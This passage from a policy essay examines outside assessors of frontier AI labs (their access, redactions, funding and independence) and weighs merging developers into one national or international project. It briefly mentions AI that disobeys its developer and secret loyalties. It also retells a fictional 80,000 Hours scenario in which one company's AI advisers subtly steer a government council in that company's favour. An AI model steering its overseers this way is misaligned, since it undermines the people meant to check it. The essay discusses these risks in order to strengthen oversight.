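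METR has the widest access at Anthropic, roughly equal to that of the company's own risk team. It cannot access some material, including customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it can redact, but METR can state publicly what access it received.

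OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

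Under one of Transluce's terms, its complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This partly makes up for the redactions, because the committee would see evidence withheld from the public.

The first results from Anthropic show the value and limits of such access. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company treated more than a doubling as plausible in a confidential version of its report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

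Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it announced in October.

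Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the company and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers that Anthropic's assessors lack. A law could guarantee assessors access, but they would still have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, a gap that Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wants the evidence to be public so that safety standards don't rest on assessors' private judgement.

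There is also no settled way to pay assessors. Anthropic says they should not depend financially on the company they assess, but it will pay the consultancy Accenture directly because no shared or government fund exists. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce is accepting compute, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal for government support by 15 December.

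Most of this work concerns AI that disobeys its developer. Extreme power concentration could also come from AI that obeys perfectly, so assessors would need a mandate to look for secret loyalties and to review how a company's leaders use its best models.

### One project or several

A government could merge the leading developers into one national project, or several governments could run an international one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. A merger would end the race between the companies involved and make their models easier to guard. But it might speed up the race with China, and the companies would no longer act as checks on one another.

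A fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours shows how such a project could go wrong. The US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. One company, Apex AI, has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which subtly steer decisions in its favour. The council would need independent AI to check Apex's advice, but the merger would have left few organisations able to build it. That difficulty is real, although the story is not evidence that such an outcome is likely.

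In an international project, governments could watch one another. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a partial precedent. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, and later agreements capped any member at 40 percent. But AI has far more military value than communications satellites. A closer comparison may be the 1946 American plan to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. China could object in the same way to a project that was based in the United States and used American chips.

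Several private developers under common rules would race more than a single project would, but customers, courts and rivals could still restrain each of them. A single project would be preferable only if racing were likely to cause a disaster that supervision could not prevent. Even then, courts and legislators would need their own technical staff, and auditors would need a legal right of access, before the developers merged, because afterwards the people they were meant to restrain would already control the best AI.

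The table shows which sources of power each proposal would reduce if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Control of compute | Customers' dependence | Concentrated wealth | Secret or unchecked use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute and a research commons | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Open-weight release | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Interoperability and rights to switch | No | Yes | No | No |
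| Separating cloud from models | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Profit sharing or public stakes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Published rules for models | No | No | No | Partly |
| Monitoring internal use | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside assessors | No | No | No | Partly |
| Single national or international project | Moves it to governments | Could worsen it | Partly | Could worsen it |
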